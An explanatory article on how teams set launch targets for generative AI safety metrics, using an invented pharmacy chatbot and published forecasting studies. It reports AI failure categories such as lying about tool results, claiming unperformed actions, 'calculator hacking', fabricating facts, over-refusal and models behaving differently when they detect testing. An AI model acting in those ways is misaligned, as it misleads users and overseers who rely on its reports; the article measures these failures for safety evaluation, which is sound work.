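# Setting launch targets for generative AI safety from failure patterns, likelihood of encounter and severity of harm

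## What a launch target is and what goes into it

A launch target is the value that a safety metric must reach before a team releases a product. In generative AI, such metrics mostly count failures, such as insulting replies, dangerous instructions and false medical advice. Developers cannot be sure of bringing these counts to zero, because users will make far more kinds of request than anyone can test beforehand. In its safety guidance for developers who build on its models through the Gemini API, Google says they "can never guarantee perfection", however much they test. A team therefore has to set a maximum acceptable rate for each kind of unsafe output.

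A test score alone is not enough to decide whether a product is ready to launch. Suppose that a system answers 1,000 test prompts, that 25 of the answers break its maker's rules (a rate of 2.5%), and that the finished product will hold 100,000 conversations a month. If the testers drew their prompts at random from ordinary use, the company can expect about 2,500 bad answers a month. If specialists wrote the prompts to provoke failures, and only one real conversation in 10,000 resembles them, the company can expect about ten such conversations a month and one bad answer roughly every four months. The same score can therefore correspond to failure counts that differ by a factor of 10,000. Neither count measures how much the failures harm people. A company may accept 2,500 slightly brusque replies a month but refuse to risk one wrong dose of heart medicine every four months.

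### Google's guidance

In its developer page on safety and fairness in generative AI, Google advises teams to first define a metric for each aspect of content quality that matters to the product. Then "a separate risks analysis can determine the performance targets for launch". This analysis should take into account loss patterns, how likely users are to encounter them, and the impact of the harms. Google gives no further advice on targets, such as a formula for combining the three inputs, a scale for rating harm or an example of a target.

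The page also doesn't define "loss patterns". In machine learning, a loss is usually the error that training tries to reduce, but Google's safety staff also use the word for a failed safety test. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a public summary of the model's abilities and limits, reports that reviewers checked flagged outputs by hand and found that the "losses" were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". A loss pattern, then, is the way failures on a safety metric cluster in certain kinds of input and output. Twenty-five failures spread across every topic give the same score as twenty-five that all concern children's medicines, but the two cases need different fixes and probably different targets. A failure mode is one named kind of unsafe result, with its own row in the analysis and its own target.

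The page is old for this field and still sends readers to the documentation of the PaLM API, the service for an earlier family of Google models, which Google decommissioned on 15 August 2024 in favour of the Gemini API. Google's newer guidance, for the Gemini API, keeps the main idea and adds advice on timing. It asks developers to consider both the likelihood and the seriousness of harm, and to think about minimum acceptable levels for their safety metrics before they run any tests. Google says this lets the team judge the results against its expectations and collect test data for the metrics it cares about most. Another reason to choose the minimum first is that a team that has already seen the results will be tempted to pick one that the system meets.

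The same guidance compares two applications to show why likelihood and impact need separate treatment. A haiku generator made for fun probably poses less severe risks than an application that summarises legal documents and helps law firms to draft contracts. But a wider range of people may use the haiku generator, so it may receive more requests that are hostile or accidentally worded in a way that causes a failure. It could therefore fail more often than the legal application but do less damage.

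Google sets launch targets for its own models. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that the models met or improved on "launch thresholds" for child safety developed by expert teams, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card says the same of that model. Neither document gives the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. An outside developer who wants to follow the guidance has a list of three inputs but must work out how to set a target from them.

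### What the tests measure

A metric is a quantity that a team calculates the same way each time, so that it can compare one version of a system with another or with a target. The main metric here is the violation rate, the share of outputs on a given test set that break the content policy. The policy lists what a product must not generate. It varies by product, so the same text can count as a violation in one product but not in another. In its advice on writing policies, Google gives the example of an application that suggests family activities, which might prohibit violent content, and one that summarises users' science-fiction ideas, which might allow it.

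The grader is the person or model that labels an output as safe or unsafe. A vague policy makes graders disagree, which makes it harder to know whether a model meets its standard. Google's definition of the violation rate is a little loose, because it describes the number of violating outputs as "usually measured by interrater reliability". Interrater reliability is the degree to which graders agree with one another, so it shows how far to trust the count of violating outputs but cannot replace that count.

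The definition also specifies a "balanced adversarial dataset" that covers all the applicable harms and uses. This balance helps testers find faults because it gives rare harms enough prompts to show up, but it also makes the mix of prompts differ from what users will send. Testers choose the prompts in a challenge set because they are likely to produce failures, whereas they sample the prompts in a representative set to match real use. Google's adversarial tests use challenge sets that deliberately include edge cases and unusual examples. A violation rate from a challenge set is useful for comparing two versions of a system, but it can be badly wrong as a forecast of the rate users will see.

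*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, treats this as a problem of external validity, or how well a result holds outside the setting that produced it. It notes that developers generally evaluate AI in controlled and somewhat artificial conditions. It suggests using a wide range of prompts to imitate different users, modelling prompts on how customers already use existing products (where the privacy policy allows), or recruiting people whose prompts can go straight into the tests. Deployment simulation takes the second idea further by replaying past real conversations with a new model.

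A system that answers nothing would meet any target for violation rate, so a team also needs the over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the system declines or leaves unanswered. Google's nearest equivalent is the "blank response rate", which counts blank responses to prompts that the product is supposed to answer. Over-refusal is somewhat broader, since a polite refusal to explain how to take paracetamol is not blank but still fails the customer. Lowering either the violation rate or the over-refusal rate often raises the other, and Google warns developers that they will have to decide how to trade off metrics when a change improves one and worsens another. It adds that they may want to look at the worst performance across a test set as well as the average.

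### Development and assurance evaluations

Who runs a test affects how much its result should count in a release decision. Google's toolkit for developers lists four kinds of safety evaluation. The development team uses development evaluations throughout training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) to see how the model compares with its launch criteria and whether fixes have worked. A group outside the development team carries out assurance evaluations for governance and review, usually at the end of a major training run or milestone. In red teaming, specialists attack the system in a less structured way to find weaknesses that the standard tests miss. Independent experts carry out external evaluations and may design their own tests.

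Assurance tests are kept separate from development tests because a development team sees its test results repeatedly and adjusts the model in response, so the model may improve more on those particular prompts than it does in general. Weidinger and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, and data contamination, in which test material gets into the training data. Their remedy is to withhold the assurance prompts from the development team and share only high-level findings. The team might learn that the model does poorly on harassment, for example, without seeing the prompts that exposed the problem. Meeting a launch target on development tests is therefore a sign of progress, but the assurance result is better evidence for a decision to release.

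Google's assurance results for Gemini 2.5 went to its Responsibility and Safety Council as part of the release review, and to the teams putting the model into products, who used them to add protections such as safety filters. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, while application launches go through separate centralised expert risk reviews and several application-focused forums. This distinction matters to anyone building on another company's model, because meeting its maker's thresholds does not show that a pharmacy or a bank can safely put the model in front of customers.

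Google updates its adversarial test prompts as risks and models develop, and *Gemini 2.5* acknowledges that this can make strict comparison between model families difficult. Public benchmarks, by contrast, stay fixed, and once capable models score close to 99% on them, they no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. A target such as "below 1%" therefore means little without the name and version of its test set. If testers make the prompts harder but keep the same number, they tighten the target, even if they don't mean to.

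### From failures to harm

Severity is how bad the harm is if the failure occurs. It is easy to confuse with the likelihood that an output is unsafe at all, and the filters in the Gemini API show the difference. They block content according to the probability that it is unsafe and take no account of severity. Google illustrates this with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might receive the higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might well think the second more violent. (That probability is a judgement about one piece of text. It is not an estimate of how often users will come across such text.)

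How often they will come across it depends on two further quantities. A trigger is the kind of user input or situation in which a failure mode can occur. It need not be hostile: one of Google's examples is a plain request to describe a person of a particular ethnicity, to which a model gives a racist answer. The trigger share is the share of conversations that contain the trigger, and the conditional failure rate is the share of triggers to which the system responds unsafely. Multiplied together they give the encounter rate, the share of all real conversations in which the failure occurs. The basic relation for one failure mode over a given period is then:

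expected harm = number of conversations × trigger share × conditional failure rate × severity

or, in symbols,

H = N × t × f × s

The first three factors give the expected number of failures, and the fourth converts that number into an amount of harm. For the specialists' prompts above, N is 100,000, t is 0.0001 and f is 0.025, which gives 0.25 failures a month. For ordinary prompts, every conversation counts as a trigger, so t is 1 and the result is 2,500 failures a month. The two products would do equal expected harm only if each failure of the first were 10,000 times as severe as each failure of the second. That ratio is large, but perhaps not absurd if the first product's failures can kill people and the second's only annoy them.

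The most difficult term in this relation is s, partly because an unsafe answer does not always hurt anyone. Weidinger and colleagues point out that a user given false information may be misinformed or may spot the error, and that tests of the model alone cannot show which. Harm also depends on who the user is. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models for real users, uses one scale from 1 to 7 for the likelihood that a particular user will come to harm and another for how severe the harm would be. Advice to take on major debt scores 7 for likelihood when the user has no income. So s has to be an average over everyone who receives the unsafe answer, including those who ignore it, or else the chance of injury must be added as a fifth factor. It also has to be a real quantity, such as money lost or days of illness, because a score of 6 on a seven-point scale does not mean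 twice the harm of a 3. Risk matrices, the grids in which many organisations combine ranked likelihood with ranked severity, have the same problem.

Even a perfect estimate of H would not be enough to decide whether to launch. An organisation also needs a risk tolerance, which is the amount and kind of risk it has said it will accept. The concept appears in risk-management guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The kind of risk matters because expected harm can come out the same for a great many small injuries as for one death, and an organisation may not want to treat the two alike. The launch target expresses the tolerance in a form that a tester can check. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. It is measured for the whole product, so a filter that catches bad answers, or a human expert who reads each answer before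 anyone acts on it, can make it much smaller than the model's own violation rate would suggest.

### An invented example

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants to put a chat assistant on its website. It expects 1,000,000 conversations a month, and its team has identified three failure modes. In mode A, the assistant insults a customer. In mode B, it gives wrong advice about the dose of a medicine. In mode C, it replies unsafely to a user who is thinking of suicide, for example by answering a question about overdoses as if it were routine. An insult harms the customer's dignity and loses the pharmacy some goodwill, while a wrong dose can put someone in hospital and an unsafe reply to a suicidal person can contribute to a death. The triggers also differ, since anyone might be insulted, but only customers who ask about doses can be given a wrong one. If the team pooled the three modes into a single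 violation rate, a drop in insults could hide a rise in dosing errors, so each mode needs its own target.

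## Sorting test failures into patterns

"Loss pattern" has no standard definition, and Google's use of the phrase varies. Google Cloud's *Analyze evaluation results and failure clusters*, a help page for companies that build AI agents, treats a loss pattern as an entry in a fixed list. It gives two lists of 13 patterns each. One pattern, "Hallucination of Action", covers an agent that claims to have done something it has not done. The lists cover whether an agent completes its task and uses its tools properly, so they would be little help with insults or wrong doses. Here the phrase has the broader meaning of how failures cluster, and a team divides that pattern into named failure modes.

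*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) concludes that no single canonical taxonomy exists, because different clustering methods can bring out different aspects of the same data. A team that sets launch targets needs groups in which one target makes sense for every failure, so the failures in a group should have similar triggers and do similar harm. No single severity rating would fit a group that held both rude remarks and death threats.

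### From failed outputs to failure modes

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, describe a sorting procedure adapted from qualitative research. An expert in the product's subject reads traces, which are records of users' interactions with the system, and writes open-ended notes on what went wrong in each. The expert then groups similar notes into categories and counts the failures in each category. An AI agent can look for likely instances of the same failures, which the expert accepts or rejects, but only after the expert has annotated at least 30 traces alone. The expert stops when new traces neither reveal new failure modes nor change the existing ones. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces.

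A sample of 100 random traces is enough to find common faults, but a failure that affects one conversation in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in it. A safety team therefore has to collect failures from several places. Challenge sets supply the kinds of failure the team expected, red teaming supplies stranger ones, and real logs show what goes wrong in ordinary use. *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Meier-Hellstern, 2023) reports that Google also asks outsiders to help find "unknown unknowns", partly through a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler. The team should record where each failure came from, because a red teamer who discovers a weakness can produce 50 examples of it in an afternoon, and those examples would distort any rate that included them.

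The record of each failure should also include the trigger, the type of output, the user group, the language and the length of the conversation, since a pattern may show up in only one of these. Length matters because safety training can become less effective as a conversation goes on. OpenAI says, for example, that ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but respond less safely after many messages. Researchers use the term "slice finding" for the automatic search for groups of inputs on which a model does badly. Early methods relied on recorded details like these, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains, so they could miss a pattern if nobody had recorded the relevant detail.

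Once a group has a name, the team writes a rule that a grader can apply. For the invented pharmacy's mode B, the rule might be that a reply fails if it states a dose, an interval or a daily maximum that is wrong for the patient described. The rule also has to settle awkward cases, such as whether a correct adult dose fails when the customer never mentions that the patient is a child. A reply that only says "ask your pharmacist" would pass, though it might count towards the over-refusal rate. Real rules can be very long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses a document of over 300 lines for harassment alone, with required elements, decision logic, notes on boundaries and worked examples.

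Graders then apply the finished rule to every output, including the ones they read before the rule existed. Otherwise the count for a failure mode depends on when someone first noticed it. *Automating Error Analysis* (Husain, 2026) describes a tool that automatically rechecks outputs each time the human reviewer identifies a new pattern.

### How fine the groups should be

A low failure rate for a broad group can hide a high rate in part of it. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, or 2%. If 900 of the prompts are short conversations with 9 failures and the other 100 are long conversations with 11, the failure rate is 1% for short conversations and 11% for long ones. The system would still meet a target of 3% for the whole group.

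Narrow groups have too few cases for the team to tell an improvement from luck. In a group of 20 prompts, one failure moves the rate by five percentage points. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) handles this by instructing the model that sorts the failures to leave a cluster unmapped if it is mixed, vague or too small to support a label. That rule is sensible for ordinary faults but risky for severe ones. If an assistant encourages one user to commit suicide, the team should give that failure its own row at once and write more prompts like the one that caused it.

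A reasonable compromise is to split a group of failures only when its parts differ in trigger, severity or remedy. The team can still compare subgroups within a failure mode without giving each one a target. PNNL's *RAIEv*, a set of evaluation tools from a US national laboratory, supports such comparisons, for example between long and short documents.

### What to count

A team can count unsafe outputs, conversations that contain one, or users who receive one, and the resulting rates may differ by a factor of several. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. These figures measure how often a triggering situation occurs rather than how often the model fails, but failure rates also depend on the unit counted.

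Converting a failure rate from one unit to another, such as from replies to conversations, requires knowing how the failures are grouped. Suppose graders find ten unsafe replies among 100,000, and every conversation contains ten replies. The rate per reply is 0.01%. If the ten failures happened in ten different conversations, 10 of the 10,000 conversations went wrong, or 0.1%. If they all happened in one conversation, the rate per conversation is 0.01%.

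The conversation is usually the best unit for a launch target, because the encounter rate is a share of conversations and because some harms build up gradually. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be "spread across messages", and Berlin and Swanda grade whole conversations because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful after what came before. But grading single replies is simpler and shows which reply failed. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues grade only the last reply in each conversation and report failures per 100,000 replies. Counting users makes most sense when the harm builds up in one person, as with emotional dependence on a chatbot.

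Some outputs fail in two ways. If a customer hints at suicide and asks how much paracetamol is safe, a reply that ignores the hint and gives too high a limit belongs to both mode B and mode C. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* warns that examples that fit several labels can create noise and duplication. One way to avoid this is to allow only one label per output. *PL-Guard* (2025), a set of safety tests in Polish, did so after 99% of its items were found to have only one hazard class. Another is to record only the first fault. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) labels the first major error in each wrong answer, since later errors often follow from it.

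Both shortcuts suit debugging better than target setting. If graders file the paracetamol reply only under dosing, the count for mode C is too low. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each failure mode is safer. The reply then counts under every mode it fits, but only once in the overall total, so the counts for the modes may add up to more than the total.

### The pharmacy's results

The invented pharmacy's team writes a balanced challenge set of 3,000 prompts, with 1,000 for each failure mode. For simplicity, we assume that no reply fails in more than one way.

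| Failure mode | Prompts | Failures | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting replies | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| B: wrong dosage advice | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| All prompts | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% |

The overall rate of 2.5% does not describe any of the three modes. It is half the rate for insults and five times the rate for wrong doses. It also depends on how the team divided the prompts. With 1,800 prompts for mode A and 600 for each of the others, the same assistant's expected failures would be 90, 3 and 12, and the overall rate would be 3.5%.

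A drop in insults can also hide a rise in dosing errors. If a new version halves the insults to 25 but gives 20 wrong doses instead of 5, the overall failure rate still falls to about 2.2%. Because insults make up two thirds of failures, a team that tries to lower the overall rate will naturally start with them.

The team cannot rank the modes by importance from their separate rates alone, because those rates leave out trigger share and severity. Mode B's five failures are too few to subdivide by medicine or language, but the team can read all five and write new prompts around whatever they have in common.

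### Finding failures that nobody listed

A team needs an "other" category for failures that fit none of its rules, and someone has to read those failures regularly. Automated methods can search for new failure modes on a larger scale by clustering failures that have already happened or by trying to provoke new ones.

Clustering usually starts with embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. *ProbeLLM* (2026) includes the model's output in the embedding as well as the question, so that cases group by how the model failed and not just by topic. An algorithm then finds dense regions and sets outliers aside as noise. To find where a failure mode ends, the method compares failures at the edge of each cluster with the most similar cases that the model handled correctly. This comparison helps in writing a grader's rule, which has to describe the same boundary in words.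 A safety team should still read the outliers, because a rare and serious failure may look like noise.

A language model can also do the sorting. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues gave a model a sample of about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 datasets. It wrote a short label for each error, merged the labels into categories and revised them over several rounds, ending with 17 main categories that covered 95.2% of the errors. When a second model was given an error's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since guessing would score 50%. The errors were also mostly failures of ability, such as miscalculations, rather than safety failures.

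People can sort failures into groups without checking every one. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm choose which errors a person should check for membership of a group. On several groups of errors in classifying toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available membership labels. People had defined those groups beforehand, so the experiment shows that the method saves labour but is weaker evidence that it can find a group nobody has thought of.

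Users' reactions can also help find failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, work out whether the model did something wrong, and cluster the results. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, a fault that became clear only when the user complained. The method is less suited to failures that please the user, since a customer who receives a wrong dose, for example, may thank the assistant and leave.

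Model-based auditing creates new conversations. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released a tool for this called Petri in October 2025. Researchers describe in ordinary language what they want to investigate. An auditor model then holds conversations with the model under test, and judge models score them and pass the most worrying to people. The pilot used 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

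An auditor's findings depend heavily on its set-up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether extra material would help a Petri auditor to elicit particular behaviours. Access to a codebase sometimes led the auditor to elicit less of the behaviour, and transcripts of the target model's past behaviour brought no convincing benefit. Finding no examples of a failure mode is therefore weak evidence that it is absent. Ten examples would establish that it exists, but not how common it is.

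Williams and colleagues add a numerical check on what an audit could have missed. They replay real conversations using a new model and search the replies for new types of misbehaviour. This search would have caught "calculator hacking", a new fault in GPT-5.1. They then settle on a fixed grader for each known type, and after release they search real traffic for types not already known. They assume that their search will find any new type that appears at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A type with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. The guarantee depends on the assumption about the search, and for the worst harms even 0.00286% may be far too high.

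### When graders disagree about the label

Counts by failure mode are only useful if graders agree on what belongs in each, and they often disagree. In OpenAI's work on sensitive conversations, clinicians agreed with each other in 71–77% of cases about whether a response was desirable. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that 27.5% of prompts switched between safe and harmful when new annotators relabelled them. Those prompts were deliberately chosen as borderline cases, so the figure for ordinary prompts is probably lower.

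Disagreement can also vary by type of harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three automated graders using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The pairs scored 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. One grader, ShieldGemma, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than the others, but more about chemical weapons and explosives. With such a grader, one failure mode could look safer than another only because the grader is less sensitive to it. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found that a model's labels matched people's better on harmful instructions (0.71) than on political manipulation (0.61). A team should therefore measure agreement separately for each failure mode and, because agreement can also vary across cultures, for each language if there are enough cases.

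The remedy for disagreement between graders depends on its cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes. Graders may have misunderstood the task, for instance by labelling the user's message instead of the reply, and need better training. The policy may be unclear. For example, a ban on "offensive language" does not settle whether a teacher may quote it. Or graders may hold different values, and the organisation has to decide whose view counts. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases but hides the cause of the disagreement. Statistical corrections for grader error have the same limitation, because they need a correct answer to compare with.

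Berlin and Swanda tested how much more detailed rules help. They gave people and language models the same long rule documents and asked each to judge the user's intent in conversations. On non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous in 30% of conversations, compared with 8% for three models from different companies. The gap was small on harassment, at 4.3% for people and 3.8% for models. People tended to choose one category when several applied, and to react to alarming words without working through the rule. Replacing one-paragraph definitions with the long documents reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on real ChatGPT conversations. Agreement between models shows that a rule is clear, but people still have to decide whether it sets the right boundary.

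### Borrowed categories and saturated tests

A team that copies its failure categories from a policy document may group together failures that need different fixes. For example, a pharmacy's policy might forbid "harmful medical content", which would cover both wrong doses and unsafe replies to suicidal users. Husain says that writing a rubric before looking at any data is a common mistake. Categories based on what a test is meant to measure can be equally misleading. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors on three demanding benchmarks, chosen largely to test reasoning, had little to do with reasoning. Many were miscalculations or answers with a required part missing.

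Categories from public test sets carry a similar risk. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has seven categories but does not define their boundaries, according to Berlin and Swanda. Anyone who uses a testing tool that includes HarmBench inherits those categories. A team still needs the policy document as a checklist, because the recorded failures are only those that past tests and users happened to provoke. It should keep a row for unsafe replies to suicidal users even if it has never seen one. The failures can also improve the policy. Weidinger and colleagues note that evaluations can prompt changes to a policy when they expose new problems or ambiguities.

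A test set can also stop producing failures to sort. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant that its earlier standard tests for disallowed content had become "relatively saturated", so it introduced harder ones based on cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. The harder tests produce failures again, but their prompts reflect the weaknesses of older models and may miss a fault that only the new model has. If the pharmacy's next version gives no wrong doses on the same 1,000 prompts, the team should still keep mode B in the analysis and test it with new questions about doses.

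## Estimating how often users will meet each failure

The invented pharmacy's team now has a violation rate for each of its three failure modes. To set targets, it also needs to know how often each failure will occur in a million real conversations a month.

### Why challenge-set rates are poor forecasts

OpenAI's harder tests for disallowed content use a challenge set drawn from real conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic" and gives a similar warning about the tests for users under 18. OpenAI also runs the main challenge set without the filters and other safeguards used in the finished product.

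Williams and colleagues give GPT-5.4's failure rates both on the challenge set and in real use. The last column below shows the challenge-set rate divided by the real-use rate.

| Category | Failures on challenge prompts | Failures per 100,000 real replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
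| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |

The ratio varies by a factor of about 20 across the rows, so a team can't just divide all its test results by the same number. The order of the categories changes too. Graphic violence has a much higher failure rate than sexual content on the challenge prompts, but sexual content is eight times as common in real use. The model passed every challenge prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, yet it failed in that category about once in every 9,000 real replies.

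Williams and colleagues also tried a separate conversion for each category. They fitted a line to the logarithms of three earlier models' challenge-set and real rates, then used it to estimate GPT-5.4's real rates. This worked fairly well for harassment (47.6 estimated, 63.4 observed) but badly for non-violent wrongdoing (0.7 estimated, 11.4 observed) and extremism (0.1 estimated, 4.6 observed). Three models provide very few points for fitting a line, and most developers will have fewer.

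A challenge set produces a higher failure rate than real use because nearly every prompt in it contains a trigger, while most real conversations contain none, and because its triggers are harder than usual. Both effects vary between failure modes, so no single correction will work for all of them.

### Two ways to estimate an encounter rate

A team can estimate the trigger share and the conditional failure rate separately and multiply them, or it can run the system on a representative set of inputs and count the failures.

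Suppose the invented pharmacy already has a chat service staffed by people. Its team reads a random sample of those conversations and finds that 2% contain a complaint or a hostile message, the kinds of message that the AI assistant tends to answer with insults. Another 4% contain a question about a dose, and 0.1% contain some sign of suicidal thoughts. The team multiplies each share by the matching failure rate from its challenge set.

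| Failure mode | Trigger share | Conditional failure rate | Encounter rate | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting replies | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| B: wrong dosage advice | 4% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 200 |
| C: unsafe replies to suicidal users | 0.1% | 2% | 0.002% | 20 |

On the challenge set, unsafe replies to suicidal users were four times as common as wrong doses. In real conversations they are a tenth as common, because customers ask about doses 40 times as often as they show signs of suicidal thoughts.

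This calculation is only right if the challenge prompts are about as hard as real triggers. If the testers wrote unusually tricky dosing questions, and the assistant gets only 0.1% of ordinary ones wrong, the estimate for mode B falls from 200 to 40 a month. The team can avoid this error by running the assistant on real dosing questions from the staffed service. Collecting 1,000 of these would mean reading about 25,000 random conversations. Collecting 1,000 conversations with suicidal customers would mean reading about a million, so the team would search for likely cases with keywords or a classifier. Searching takes much less reading but tends to miss customers who only hint at suicidal thoughts.

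Counting failures on a representative set doesn't require a list of triggers, so it can also catch failures in situations that nobody thought of. But most of the conversations contain nothing that could go wrong. In 100,000 conversations, the pharmacy should expect about 100 insults, 20 wrong doses and two unsafe replies to suicidal users. Two cases are too few for a useful estimate, and some failures are too rare to sample at all.

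Grader errors also matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of safe conversations, a million conversations will produce about 1,000 false alarms for mode C and at most 20 real failures. Someone has to check the flagged conversations before the team treats the count as a rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

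A team that can use both methods should compare the results. If the representative set shows 400 wrong doses per million conversations and the multiplication gives 200, the team has probably missed a trigger or underestimated how hard real questions are.

### The risk to one user

The encounter rate is a share of conversations, but a regular customer has many conversations. If the encounter rate is p, the chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

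1 − (1 − p)^n

At the invented pharmacy, p is 0.02% for wrong doses, so a customer who has 30 conversations has about a 0.6% chance of getting at least one. The same customer has about a 3% chance of an insult. When these chances are small, n × p is a good approximation.

The formula assumes that every conversation carries the same risk and that failures are independent, but neither is quite true. A customer who takes six medicines may ask about doses in every conversation, so their risk each time is the conditional failure rate of 0.5%. Over 30 conversations, that gives them about a 14% chance of getting at least one wrong dose. A customer who only asks about opening hours has almost no risk of a wrong dose, so the average of 0.6% is a poor estimate for both customers.

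Failures may also repeat for the same user. If the assistant is always wrong about one medicine, a customer who asks about it 30 times will get 30 wrong answers, while customers who take other medicines will get none. The monthly total could still be 200 wrong doses, but fewer people would receive them, and each would be more likely to follow the advice because it never changes. Where customers log in, the team can check for this by counting affected users as well as affected conversations.

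### Replaying old conversations

A company that is replacing one model with another can take its representative prompts from its own logs. Williams and colleagues tested this method, deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete the rest.
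2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and calculate how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

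The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Of its 20 categories of failure, 11 concerned disallowed content and sensitive conversations, and 9 concerned misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool. The study excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Leaving out attachments could matter a great deal for a pharmacy whose customers send photographs of their prescriptions.

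The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. So the main GPT-5.4 forecasts came after the release, but the researchers could not have fitted them to the results.

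The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases across the three releases, the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the challenge prompts in seven. Three of the challenge prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the scores could not show a change. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenge prompts in 16.

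The forecast rates were also fairly close to the observed ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This correlation slightly overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, and across such a wide range forecasts can be wrong by a factor of two or three and still correlate strongly with the outcomes.

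### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but overall it didn't. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

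Some of the forecasts, in failures per 100,000 replies, show how mixed the results were:

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

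The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the assumption of no change would have missed. It also wrongly forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. The scoring method gives most weight to common failures, and these two results almost cancelled out.

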